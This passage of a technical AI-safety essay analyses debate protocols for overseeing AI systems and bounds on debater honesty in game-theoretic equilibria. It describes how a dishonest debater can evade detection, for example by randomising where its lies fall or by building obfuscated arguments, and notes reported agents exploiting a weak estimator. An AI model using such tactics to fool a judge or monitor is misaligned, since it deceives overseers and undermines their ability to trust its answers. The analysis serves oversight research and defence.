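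The lower and upper bounds are equal, so Alice wins with probability exactly $v$ in every CCE, however closely the debaters' choices are correlated.

Each debater's own mix of policies is also optimal, meaning that it guarantees the value against every opponent. Let $\sigma_A$ be the distribution of Alice's policies in $\sigma$, ignoring Bob's. If Bob always played policy $b$, Alice would win with probability $u(\sigma_A,b)$. Bob cannot gain by switching to $b$, so $u(\sigma_A,b)\ge v$ for every $b$. The same argument applies to Bob's mix. If the debaters drew their policies independently from these two mixes, they would be in a Nash equilibrium.

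In an ε-CCE, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to a fixed strategy, so Alice's winning probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $v$, and Alice's mix guarantees a winning probability of at least $v-2\varepsilon$. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) gives a short proof that the two players' mixes then form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves the same for two-player zero-sum games played in stages.

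Whether an answer is correct depends only on Alice's policy, because Alice answers before Bob speaks. Average honesty in a CCE is therefore the same as in the Nash equilibrium formed by the two mixes. So the search for the least honest CCE only needs to cover Nash equilibria, which is not true of games in general.

We can't tell from the value alone how honest that equilibrium is, as the coin-flipping judge shows. To bound honesty, we need to assume something about whom the judge favours.

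### The completeness-soundness bound

Complexity theorists describe a debate protocol with two numbers. **Completeness** $c$ means an honest Alice with a correct answer wins with probability at least $c$ against any Bob. **Soundness** $s$ means that if Alice gives a wrong answer, she wins with probability at most $s$ against an honest Bob. We denote the honest policies of Alice and Bob by $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, and assume that honest Alice knows the answer to every question.

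Take any ε-CCE. Alice would gain at most $\varepsilon$ by switching to $\hat a$, which wins with probability at least $c$, so $\mathbb{E}[u(a,b)]\ge c-\varepsilon$. Bob would gain at most $\varepsilon$ by switching to $\hat b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,\hat b)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[u(a,b)]-\varepsilon\;\ge\;c-2\varepsilon.$$

Bob's switch leaves Alice's answers as they were. Against honest Bob, the correct ones win with probability at most 1 and the wrong ones with probability at most $s$. With $H$ for the probability of a correct answer,

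$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,\hat b)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[H]+s\,(1-\mathbb{E}[H]).$$

Putting the two together gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H]\;\ge\;\frac{c-s}{1-s}-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-s}. \qquad (18)$$

Nobody appears to have published this bound, but it is a direct application of the dual certificate, with weight $1/(1-s)$ on each honest policy. When we add the debaters' gains from switching to honesty, their actual payoffs cancel because they always sum to 1. This leaves $u(\hat a,b)-u(a,\hat b)$, and completeness and soundness bound the two terms. In terms of the margin condition (17), the margin is $1-s$, and honest Alice's chance of losing, $1-c$, replaces the flaw $\eta$.

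The $2\varepsilon$ is the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note that in zero-sum games this sum equals the duality gap, which is the most Alice could win against Bob's average play minus the least Bob could concede against Alice's average play.

Complexity theorists often set $c=2/3$ and $s=1/3$, because any fixed gap is enough for their purposes. Honesty needs a larger gap, because these values give a bound of only $\frac{1/3}{2/3}=\frac12$ even with zero regret. With $c=0.99$ and $s=0.01$, the bound is $0.98/0.99$, or about 99.0%, and a regret of $\varepsilon=0.01$ for each debater lowers it to about 97.0%.

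The figure of one half is not an artefact of the proof. Suppose that on every question Alice can argue honestly, argue carelessly for the correct answer, or lie, and that Bob can be honest or aggressive. Alice's chances of winning are:

| | Honest Bob | Aggressive Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest argument** | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Careless truth** | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Lie** | 1/3 | 1 |

Here $c=2/3$ and $s=1/3$. If Bob flips a coin to choose between his two strategies, each of Alice's options wins two thirds of the time. If Alice flips a coin to choose between careless truth and lying, she wins two thirds of the time whichever strategy Bob uses. These mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which half of the answers are wrong.

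It exists because arguing carelessly for the correct answer beats honest Bob more often than arguing honestly does. If no correct answer could beat honest Bob with probability above $c$, then $c$ would replace the 1 in the derivation. The bound would become $1-2\varepsilon/(c-s)$, and every exact CCE would be fully honest. Designers can therefore strengthen the guarantee either by pushing $c$ towards 1 or by making sure that no style of argument earns more than the honest one.

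### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. It considers tasks that a person could check by reading every step, except that the full record is too long to read. One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, with a separate judgement of each study's quality.

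In the simplest version, Alice writes out all $T$ steps of the work. Bob names one step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If human judgements are consistent, the honest side always wins, so $c=1$ and $s=0$. The bound is then $1-2\varepsilon$, the best that (18) can give.

In the version for judgements that vary from person to person, Alice states at each step the probability that a rater would say yes. The debaters jointly draw a random number to determine the step's outcome, and Bob may stop the debate to challenge one probability, which the judge then checks by polling raters. The number of raters does not grow with $T$, but with the paper's constants it is about 20 million, even for a task in which small errors in the judgements cause no larger an error in the final answer.

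The theorem for this version has $c=3/5$ and $s=2/5$, so (18) guarantees only 1/3. But if the debaters play 231 times and the prize goes to whoever wins most often, Hoeffding's inequality gives $c\ge0.99$ and $s\le0.01$, because the honest side's 60% chance of winning holds in every run, whatever happened in earlier ones. The prize has to depend on the majority, because rewarding each win separately would leave the average payoffs, and so the bound, unchanged.

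For $c=1$ and $s=0$, (18) bounds the error rate by the sum of the debaters' regrets. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves nearly the same inequality for debaters who must learn how the judge decides. It compares Bob with a critic who wins every round that anyone could have won, which is a harder standard than one fixed honest policy.

The paper also shows why Bob's regret matters as much as Alice's. In one example, Alice answers the same question every round, choosing one of two answers and one of two arguments. The first argument leads the judge to the truth whatever Bob says, while the second lets Bob's reply decide the verdict. Suppose Bob always agrees with Alice. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, wins, and so never changes either. Alice is then wrong in every round and has no regret. Bob's strategy is optimal in the worst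 case, because a perfect Alice would beat any Bob. But Bob could have won every round by disagreeing, so Bob's regret is as large as possible and (18) correctly gives no guarantee.

A protocol without Bob would remove that term, and the same derivation would give $(c-s-\varepsilon)/(1-s)$. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) constructs efficient single-prover protocols that also allow for human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that these protocols need additional structure, such as a result that stays the same when a small share of the judgements is wrong.

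### A protocol that limits sensitivity

Many conclusions rest on evidence that is too extensive to check and that nobody has broken down into steps in advance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a protocol for such cases. Suppose that a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Bob could check every paper, but each of those claims might itself rest on 99 others. Three levels of this would give 970,299 claims. The protocol instead follows a single path:

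1. Alice answers the question.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into $q$ sub-claims and labels each one true or false. A rule agreed in advance, such as majority vote, must turn these labels into Alice's current answer, or Alice loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the labels. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit $\rho$, Alice loses.
4. Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities explained below, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
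5. After $d$ levels, a human judges the one remaining claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with Alice's label.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If most of the papers don't actually support it, at least 17 of those 66 labels must be wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he will find a wrong label at least a quarter of the time. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one wrong label could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might need to check all 50. Step 3 therefore rules out arguments that depend on such a narrow majority.

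The measure of sensitivity is **fractional block sensitivity**. A set of labels is *sensitive* if flipping exactly those labels would change the conclusion. Each label $i$ gets a weight $t_i\ge0$, and fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight over all labels such that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. With 66 of 99 papers, the best choice is a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66, for a total of about 3.9, which the paper rounds to 4. With 50 of 99, the total is 50. For a claim that needs all $q$ of its sub-claims to be true, it is $q$.

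Bob picks label $i$ with probability proportional to $t_i$. This works whichever labels are wrong. If Alice's conclusion is false, then correcting all the wrong labels would change it, so the wrong labels form a sensitive set. Their weights sum to at least 1 and all the weights sum to at most $\rho$, so Bob picks a wrong label with probability at least $1/\rho$. With probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, this happens at every level and the debate ends at a claim that Alice has labelled wrongly.

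By the paper's Theorem 4.2, a wrong answer loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ whatever Alice does. Honest Alice always wins if she can find a breakdown of the question that stays within the limit at every level and can label every sub-claim correctly (Theorem 4.1).

### How low regret must be

These theorems give $c=1$ and $s=1-\rho^{-d}$. Putting them into (18) gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H]\;\ge\;1-2\varepsilon\,\rho^{d}. \qquad (19)$$

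Regret therefore has to be well below $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, a wrong answer might lose only once in 64 debates. A regret of $\varepsilon=0.001$ for each debater then allows an error rate of up to 12.8%, and at $d=5$ the same regret gives no useful bound on the error rate.

The 12.8% error rate can occur even when each player's regret is only 0.001. Suppose Alice lies on 12.8% of questions and varies her lies so that no Bob can catch more than one in 64, and the actual Bob catches one in 128. Alice then wins 99.9% of debates and would gain only 0.001 by being honest. Bob wins the other 0.1% and would gain only 0.001 by following the protocol.

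Repetition again fixes this but requires more human judgements. Suppose the debaters run the protocol many times on each answer, and Alice loses the whole debate if Bob catches a wrong label even once. Regret is still 0.001 per debate, counting all the runs as one debate. The last column of the table shows what happens if the human wrongly rejects 0.1% of honest Alice's runs but never accepts a false claim.

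| Runs per debate | Highest chance that a wrong answer survives | Allowed error, perfect judge | Allowed error, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 12.8% | 19% |
| 16 | 78% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 64 | 36% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 200 | 4% | 0.2% | 19% |

With a perfect judge, 200 runs reduce the allowed error to about 0.2%, close to the limit of $2\varepsilon$. With the imperfect judge, honest Alice would lose 18% of these longer debates, and the guarantee is no better than for a single run. A more forgiving rule, under which Alice loses only after seven catches in 1,000 runs, brings the allowed error back to about 0.2%. Honest Alice then almost never loses, and a wrong answer survives about 0.5% of the time.

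This calculation assumes that runs end at a misjudged claim only by chance, but a dishonest Bob can pick sub-claims deliberately. If honest Alice's argument contains a single claim that the human would misjudge, and Bob knows which one, he can steer every run to it and win, so completeness for that question drops to zero.

One remedy is to take the choice away from Bob. According to the paper, Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to sample from it, and doesn't need to know which of Alice's labels are wrong. If the weights are as easy to compute as in a majority vote, an ordinary program could do the sampling. Only Alice would then have an incentive to cheat, and the allowed error would be $\varepsilon\rho^d$, half as much as in (19).

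Some questions may have no breakdown that stays within the limit, so honest Alice loses even with the correct answer. Call these questions difficult, and let $w$ be their share of all questions. Substituting $c=1-w$ into (18) gives a bound that is too pessimistic, because it multiplies $w$ by 64. If policies can treat every question separately, the duality gap is the average of the gaps on the individual questions, which are all nonnegative. We can then apply the argument to the remaining questions alone and count every answer to a difficult question as wrong. The error rate is then at most $w+2\varepsilon\rho^d$, so if 1% of questions are difficult, the bound rises from 12.8% to 13.8%.

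### Why no similar protocol can do much better

A cleverer protocol might need fewer judgements, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a limit. Suppose that every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, that no two of the final claims are the same, and that the checker learns about human judgement only by asking for it. A checker that is right with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever way the judgements turn out, then needs at least

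$$m\;\ge\;(1-2\delta)\,\rho^{d}$$

judgements. For $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and 99% reliability, that is 63. The repeated protocol needs 293 runs, with one judgement each, to bring a wrong answer's chance of surviving down to 1%.

The proof uses a hypothetical person who knows how often the checker asks about each final claim. If the checker asks for $m$ judgements, there is a set of claims that would reverse the conclusion if their truth values were flipped, and the checker asks about any of them with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$. So most of the time the checker cannot tell a true conclusion from a false one. This limit holds even if the checker sees the whole argument and an honest Bob helps.

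The theorem also limits how tight the honesty bound can be. If honest Alice always wins and the judge makes $m$ judgements per debate, some wrong answers must survive with probability at least $1-m\rho^{-d}$. The allowed error in (18) is therefore at least $2\varepsilon\rho^d/m$. With 16 judgements this minimum is 0.8%, and the protocol achieves 0.9%.

Getting around the limit would require knowing more about human judgement than how the judge answers individual questions. Complexity theorists have much stronger protocols for computations whose code they can inspect, but the paper considers it implausible that these would carry over to human judgement.

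### Whether honesty is a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. It contrasts this with the earlier prover-estimator protocol, where Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and the guarantee holds for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice in the usual sense, because it always wins. But Bob's honest strategy, random sampling, is not always his best reply. Suppose Alice always mislabels the same 17 of the 66 papers, and the human checks the paper Bob picks. Bob wins every time if he always picks one of those 17, but only about a quarter of the time if he samples at random. Honesty gives Bob a guarantee against every strategy Alice might use, which is weaker than dominance.

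Optimality, which *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) defines in the same way as above, is too weak to be useful for Bob. Honest Alice always wins, so the value of the game to Bob is zero, and he plays optimally even if he concedes every debate. Unlike a Bob who always concedes, honest Bob is guaranteed $\rho^{-d}$ once Alice has given a wrong answer.

The bound needs only this guarantee, because honest Bob is a baseline for comparison, not a prediction of what Bob will do. In training, Bob may well learn to target Alice's habitual lies instead of sampling. If Alice then moves the lies elsewhere, Bob starts to do worse than honest sampling would, and Bob's regret rises. The bound holds as long as average regret stays low.

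The difference affects what Bob learns. When Alice is honest, Bob loses whatever he does, so the payoffs don't reward him for staying able to catch lies. A strictly dominant strategy would not have this problem.

### When honesty depends on both debaters

All of these bounds concern whether Alice's answer is correct. If $H$ depends on what both debaters do, a CCE can be worse for $H$ than any Nash equilibrium, even in a zero-sum game. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) gives the usual view that correlation can be ignored in zero-sum games, which is right for payoffs but not for every other quantity.

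Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* notes that in the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses every move with probability 1/3. The players therefore tie a third of the time. Now suppose they never tie and the other six outcomes each occur with probability 1/6. Like the earlier pattern in which the players always tied, this is a CCE because each player still faces every move a third of the time.

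If $H$ were the probability of a tie, its lowest value would be 1/3 over Nash equilibria and 0 over CCEs. A similar gap could arise in a debate if, for instance, $H$ measured how often both debaters address the same piece of evidence. The payoffs and each debater's own mix would match those in the Nash equilibrium, so the problem would show up only in a record of joint play.

Like the always-tied pattern, this one is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to choose rock would gain by switching to scissors. In a correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game, a player earns at least the value of the game after each recommendation and exactly the value on average, so it must earn exactly the value after every recommendation. The opponent's play, given that recommendation, must therefore be optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent must then play each move with probability 1/3, so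 the tie rate returns to 1/3. Matching pennies could not have served as the example because CCEs and correlated equilibria coincide when each player has two actions, as *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) notes.

Learning may also avoid the worst CCEs. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) reports that projected gradient ascent often finds the Nash equilibrium even in games with a very large set of CCEs. The paper defines a smaller set of equilibria to describe where gradient ascent ends up. As with the mean-based learners, a bound over this smaller set would hold only for particular learning rules.

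Some measures that depend on both debaters still have a useful bound. Take the probability that the judge's verdict is correct, where a win for Alice means that the judge accepts the answer. The verdict is wrong only if Alice loses with a correct answer or wins with a wrong one. Alice loses with probability at most $1-c+\varepsilon$, and (18) limits how often the answer is wrong, so the verdict is wrong with probability at most

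$$(1-c+\varepsilon)+\frac{1-c+2\varepsilon}{1-s}.$$

With $c=0.99$, $s=0.01$ and no regret, this is about 2%, twice the limit on wrong answers.

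## Prover-estimator debate and its narrower equilibrium guarantee

The bound for debate with a fixed judge requires an honest Bob who wins often enough against every wrong answer. When an argument has many parts, such a Bob may not exist, because a false conclusion can rest on an error that neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob doesn't have to find the error. But their guarantee assumes that Bob can adapt to the Alice he faces, and he can't do this in a CCE.

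### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose $x$ is the product of two huge random primes. A standard test quickly shows that $x$ is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice claims anyway that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt x$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. When Bob disputes one range, she divides it into ten smaller ranges, and so on.

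Both debaters know that exactly one of the first ten claims is false, but to pick it Bob would have to know roughly where the factor is, and to keep picking correctly he would have to factor $x$. If all ranges look equally likely, he will guess correctly at six levels in a row only once in a million debates. In the rest, he ends up disputing a true claim and loses.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They ran into it while testing debate with human debaters, and they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has many false claims to build on but doesn't know which ones they are.

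They doubt that the primality example would fool a judge, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it has a flaw somewhere.

### How the protocol works

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then picks yes or no with Bob's probabilities, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
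2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a rule agreed in advance turns it into a verdict on the current claim. Alice wins or loses in proportion to the gap between this verdict and Bob's earlier estimate, depending on whether she bet in the right direction. A bet on "about right" pays nothing.
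4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's estimate for that subclaim.
5. After $d$ levels, a human judges the remaining claim, which settles Alice's last bet.

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. Each stake is $\rho$ times the previous one. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the stake is 1/256 for the first answer, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the three bets on Bob's consistency, and 1 for the bet that the human settles.

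In the primality example, Bob can state that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his estimate that $x$ is certainly not prime and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose a judge could check a range immediately. If Alice bets that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she earns nothing on average, even though Bob hasn't found the factor.

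### Stability and its corrected definition

An honest Alice also needs protection, since Bob could give low probabilities to true claims. The protocol protects her if her argument is **stable**. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each of Bob's subclaim probabilities is off by at most $e$, the verdict they imply is off by at most $\rho e$. The smallest such $\rho$ is the fractional block sensitivity from the previous section.

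In the example with 99 papers, suppose 66 actually support the conclusion, but Bob gives the conclusion only a 20% chance. To be consistent, his estimates for the papers must imply that the conclusion is rejected 80% of the time. Each rejection requires at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers to be counted as not supporting it, so his estimate for at least one of them must be off by at least $0.8\times17/66$, or about 0.21. Alice picks that paper. Bob's error has shrunk by at most a factor of 3.9, but the stakes have grown by a factor of 4.

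The same thing happens at every level. Let $e_d$ be Bob's error on the original question and $e_{k-1}$ his largest error on the subclaims at level $k$. Compared with telling the truth, the most he can gain is

$$\rho^{-(d+1)}e_d+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho^{-k}\big(\rho e_{k-1}-e_k\big)-e_0\;=\;-\big(\rho^{-d}-\rho^{-(d+1)}\big)e_d.$$

The terms of the sum cancel in pairs, and the result is never positive. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, Bob gains about 0.003 on the first reward from an initial error of 0.8 but loses at least 0.0125 later.

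This definition of stability comes from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the main theorem. The earlier definition considered only cases in which Bob's probability for each subclaim stayed close to the truth whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims, and it required the error in the verdict to be smaller than the errors in the subclaims. It therefore missed correlated mistakes, which the protocol allows. For example, Bob can be right about every subclaim 90% of the time and wrong about all of them at once 10% of the time. Each of his estimates is then off by 10%, and so is the verdict, so the error hasn't shrunk.

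The correction also changes the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice. It was about $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits, and is now $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which depends on the structure of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain the earlier version of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment on it, Barnes objects that stability excludes any argument whose errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step has to be right. The new definition admits such arguments but guarantees Alice little reward for them. If Alice repeatedly halves a proof of about a million steps, both halves have to be right each time, so $\rho=2$ and $d=20$, and her guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth.

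### The two theorems

Let $\kappa=1/\rho^{d+1}$ be the guaranteed reward, $u(a,b)$ be Alice's average payoff, and $H(a)$ be the share of questions that policy $a$ answers correctly. Theorem 6.1 has two parts.

**Completeness** assumes that the questions have $\rho$-stable breakdowns and that some policy $\hat a$ available to Alice answers every question and subclaim correctly. Then $\hat a$ earns at least $\kappa$ against any Bob. If each assumption fails on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of them.

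**Soundness** needs no stability. For every policy $a$ available to Alice, there is a Bob $b_a$ with

$$u(a,b_a)\;\le\;\kappa\,H(a)+\eta. \qquad (20)$$

An Alice who is always wrong therefore earns at most $\eta$ against that Bob. The designer can make $\eta$ as small as desired by allowing a larger Bob.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's estimates step by step. They start with even odds and look for a difference between the estimates and the truth that Alice's policy can detect. They adjust the estimates to remove that difference, then repeat until any difference her policy can detect is small. Each adjustment uses Alice's policy, so Bob needs only a limited multiple of her computation.

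That multiple can be very large. The bound on Bob's size grows in proportion to $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, which for 99 papers includes a factor of about $10^{89}$. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists reducing the extra computation as an open problem. The construction proves that a suitable Bob exists, but it can't be used to train him because each adjustment requires the true answers.

Theorem 6.2 covers approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice commits to her strategy first. Given a desired accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$, in every such equilibrium where each player is within $\eta=\varepsilon\kappa$ of optimal, Alice answers more than a $1-5\varepsilon$ fraction of questions correctly. This is because Bob would choose a strategy suited to her lies if she committed to lying, while she could count on a payoff of $\kappa$ if she were honest.

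Three of the five $\varepsilon$s come from $\eta$ and from the two players' imperfect play. The other two allow for questions where honest Alice has no suitable argument. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, losing every bet would lower her payoff by about 1.33, roughly 340 times $\kappa$. The constant therefore stays at 5 only if such questions make up at most about $1.5\,\varepsilon\kappa$ of the total, or 6 in 100,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. If honest Alice can recognise these questions and avoid betting on them, she loses nothing, and their share can be as high as $2\varepsilon$.

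### Why the guarantee does not cover every CCE

Soundness guarantees that, for each of Alice's policies, Bob has a policy that does well against it, but a bound over every CCE requires a single Bob policy that does well against her whole mix of policies. A small example within the protocol's rules shows how much this difference matters.

The question is whether a conference programme fits into four days without clashes, and the true answer is no. The debate has one level and four subclaims, and $\rho=4$, so the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Honest Alice answers no and supports that answer with a four-part argument. If Bob estimates truthfully, she earns 1/16.

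Dishonest Alice answers yes. She claims to have a programme and, for each of its four days, makes a subclaim that the day has no clash. Every possible programme has a clash somewhere, but she can choose which day it falls on. Bob doesn't see the programme, and the judge sees only the day she finally picks.

If Alice always puts the clash on Monday, Bob can learn to rate Monday's claim false and the others true, and she earns nothing. A similar policy for Bob defeats a clash on any other day. Soundness therefore holds for all four lies, and if Alice must commit to a single policy, she does best by being honest.

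Now suppose Alice picks the day of the clash at random in each round of training. A fixed Bob must give his estimates without knowing which day that is. If he gives each day a 50% chance of being free of clashes, Alice can pick any day, bet in the right direction and earn 1/2. If he gives each day 75%, she picks the day with the clash and earns 3/4. No set of estimates holds her below 1/2 on average, so her random lies earn at least eight times as much as honesty does against a truthful Bob.

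If Alice can choose only among honesty and these four lies, every CCE is completely dishonest. Suppose Bob is truthful about honest Alice's argument and gives each day of the false programme 50%, arranged so that at least one day always has a clash. Against this policy, Alice earns at most 1/2 from each lie and at most 1/16 from honesty. She can guarantee 1/2 by choosing a lie at random, so she earns at least 1/2 in any CCE. Bob can't gain by switching from a CCE to this policy, so Alice must also earn at least 1/2 against it, which is possible only if she never plays honestly.

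Bob knows as much about conferences as Alice does, but he doesn't know which version of Alice he is facing. When a reader asked about flaws that only Alice can locate, Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows. He suggested using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's context or reasoning.

An earlier rule from Barnes and Christiano would also work here. It saves a copy of a debater who makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. Bob could then defeat all four lies with a single fixed policy of asking the copy for the programme and looking for the clash. It is less clear how much this would help with long arguments, because the Bob in the soundness proof also relies on adjustments worked out for one particular Alice.

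### The condition that would close the gap

To cover every CCE, (20) would have to hold for randomised Alices as well. For every distribution $\pi$ over Alice's policies, there would have to be one allowed Bob, $b_\pi$, with

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a,b_\pi)]\;\le\;\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[H(a)]+\eta. \qquad (21)$$

This condition is demanding because, by the minimax theorem applied to the payoff $u(a,b)-\kappa H(a)$, (21) holds for every $\pi$ exactly when a single randomised Bob satisfies (20) against every Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives such a Bob for its own protocol, since the same sampling rule works against any wrong answer.

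The honesty bound then follows in the same way as (18). Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the debaters' regrets, and suppose honest Alice has a suitable argument on every question. Her average payoff is at least $\kappa-R_A$, because she could switch to honesty, and at most $\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[H]+\eta+R_B$, because Bob could switch to $b_\pi$, with $\pi$ the mix of policies she actually plays. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[H]\;\ge\;1-\rho^{d+1}\,(\eta+R_A+R_B). \qquad (22)$$

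Many errors are therefore possible even when regret is small. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the multiplier is 256. A regret of 0.001 for each debater allows an error rate of 51%, even if $\eta$ is zero. To guarantee 99% accuracy, the three terms in the bracket must add up to less than 0.00004, in a game where a single bet can have a payoff of 1.

The published theorem can also give a bound without (21) if Bob keeps up with Alice throughout training. Suppose that at every point in the run, Bob is within $\alpha$ of his best reply to the current Alice. Her average payoff is then at most $\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[H]+\eta+\alpha$, and it is still at least $\kappa-R_A$, so

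$$\mathbb{E}[H]\;\ge\;1-\rho^{d+1}\,(\eta+\alpha+R_A). \qquad (23)$$

Alice needs only low regret here and doesn't have to find the best policy to commit to. This fits the paper's advice to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. In the conference example, Bob would relearn the day of the clash whenever Alice moved it. But Alice has to change slowly enough for Bob to relearn the day, and his low regret does not show that he has relearned it.

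Other researchers have designed efficient low-regret debate algorithms whose average play approaches an equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that this work assumes the equilibrium answer is correct. In prover-estimator debate, that assumption can fail even when both players have no regret.

### Judging success by Alice's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that developers use Alice's payoff alone to check whether training has worked, without needing to know any true answers. If Alice can find stable arguments that she knows to be correct, her payoff at equilibrium should be close to $\kappa$, and her answers should be accurate. If she can't, Bob can push her payoff below a known threshold.

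How much the check proves depends on how well Bob plays. Let $U$ be Alice's measured payoff and $g$ the amount by which Bob could lower it with his best reply to her current policy. Then (20) gives

$$H\;\ge\;\frac{U-g-\eta}{\kappa}. \qquad (24)$$

Suppose $\kappa=1/256$ (about 0.0039), Alice earns 0.0038, and $\eta$ is 0.00004. If Bob is playing his best reply, Alice is right on at least 96% of questions. If he could earn 0.001 more by playing differently, the guarantee drops to 71%, and if he could earn 0.004 more, there is no guarantee.

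Developers can look for a better reply by training a new Bob against a frozen copy of Alice. If the new Bob lowers her payoff, $g$ is at least the size of the drop. If he doesn't, training may have missed a better Bob. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report agents that learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator. A good payoff would be most misleading in that case.

A payoff well above $\kappa$ is also a warning sign. In the conference example, Alice earns 1/2, whereas she would earn 1/16 by playing honestly against a truthful Bob. A high payoff shows that Bob is conceding more than he would by estimating truthfully against an honest Alice. It doesn't prove that Alice is lying, because an honest Alice also profits from Bob's mistakes.

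Measuring such a small payoff takes a lot of data. If Alice's payoff varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 6.6 million debates to reduce the standard error of her average payoff to 1% of 1/256. Each debate ends with a human judgement, so in practice a model that imitates human judges would have to make most of these judgements.

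## Dishonest equilibria under learned judges and shared rewards

The bound for ordinary debate depends on two features of the game. The judge follows a fixed policy, so an honest Alice with a correct answer wins with probability at least $c$. The debaters also compete for a fixed prize, so Bob gains whenever he exposes one of Alice's errors. Developers may want to give up the first feature by continuing to train a judge model on the debates it judges, or the second by rewarding several AI systems for a joint result, such as code that one system writes and another reviews.

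A judge that keeps learning is a third player in the game, so completeness and soundness depend on its current policy. But a dual certificate has to hold at every outcome, including those where the judge is useless. And if Alice and Bob share a reward, Bob may lower his own reward by exposing her dishonesty.

### One dishonest equilibrium rules out a bound

In the two-reporter game, the all-lie equilibrium already ruled out any positive bound. The same thing happens in every game that has a dishonest equilibrium, even if the players randomise. Let $\sigma$ be a Nash equilibrium with average honesty $h$. Averaging (12) over $\sigma$ gives

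$$\theta\;\le\;h+\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}\,\mathbb{E}[g_{i,a}(s)]\;\le\;h, \qquad (25)$$

because no player gains on average by deviating. If nobody is honest in $\sigma$, no certificate can prove a bound above zero. This follows directly from the theorem on dual certificates.

The rewards in the honest equilibrium don't appear in (25), so raising them doesn't remove the dishonest equilibrium. Suppose a judge could give reporters a reward of 100 for agreeing on the truth and only 1 for agreeing on the lie. A reporter who told the truth while the others lied would still earn 0, so all-lie would remain a Nash equilibrium. To remove it, the designer has to change what a reporter earns by being honest when the others lie.

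An outcome that is only close to an equilibrium limits the guarantee almost as much as an exact equilibrium does. If no deviation from it gains more than $\varepsilon$, then (25) becomes $\theta\le h+\varepsilon Y$, where $Y$ is the total weight, so a certificate needs $Y\ge(\theta-h)/\varepsilon$. With $h=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a guarantee of 90% needs a total weight of at least 90. By (13), a regret of 0.01 for each player then leaves no guarantee.

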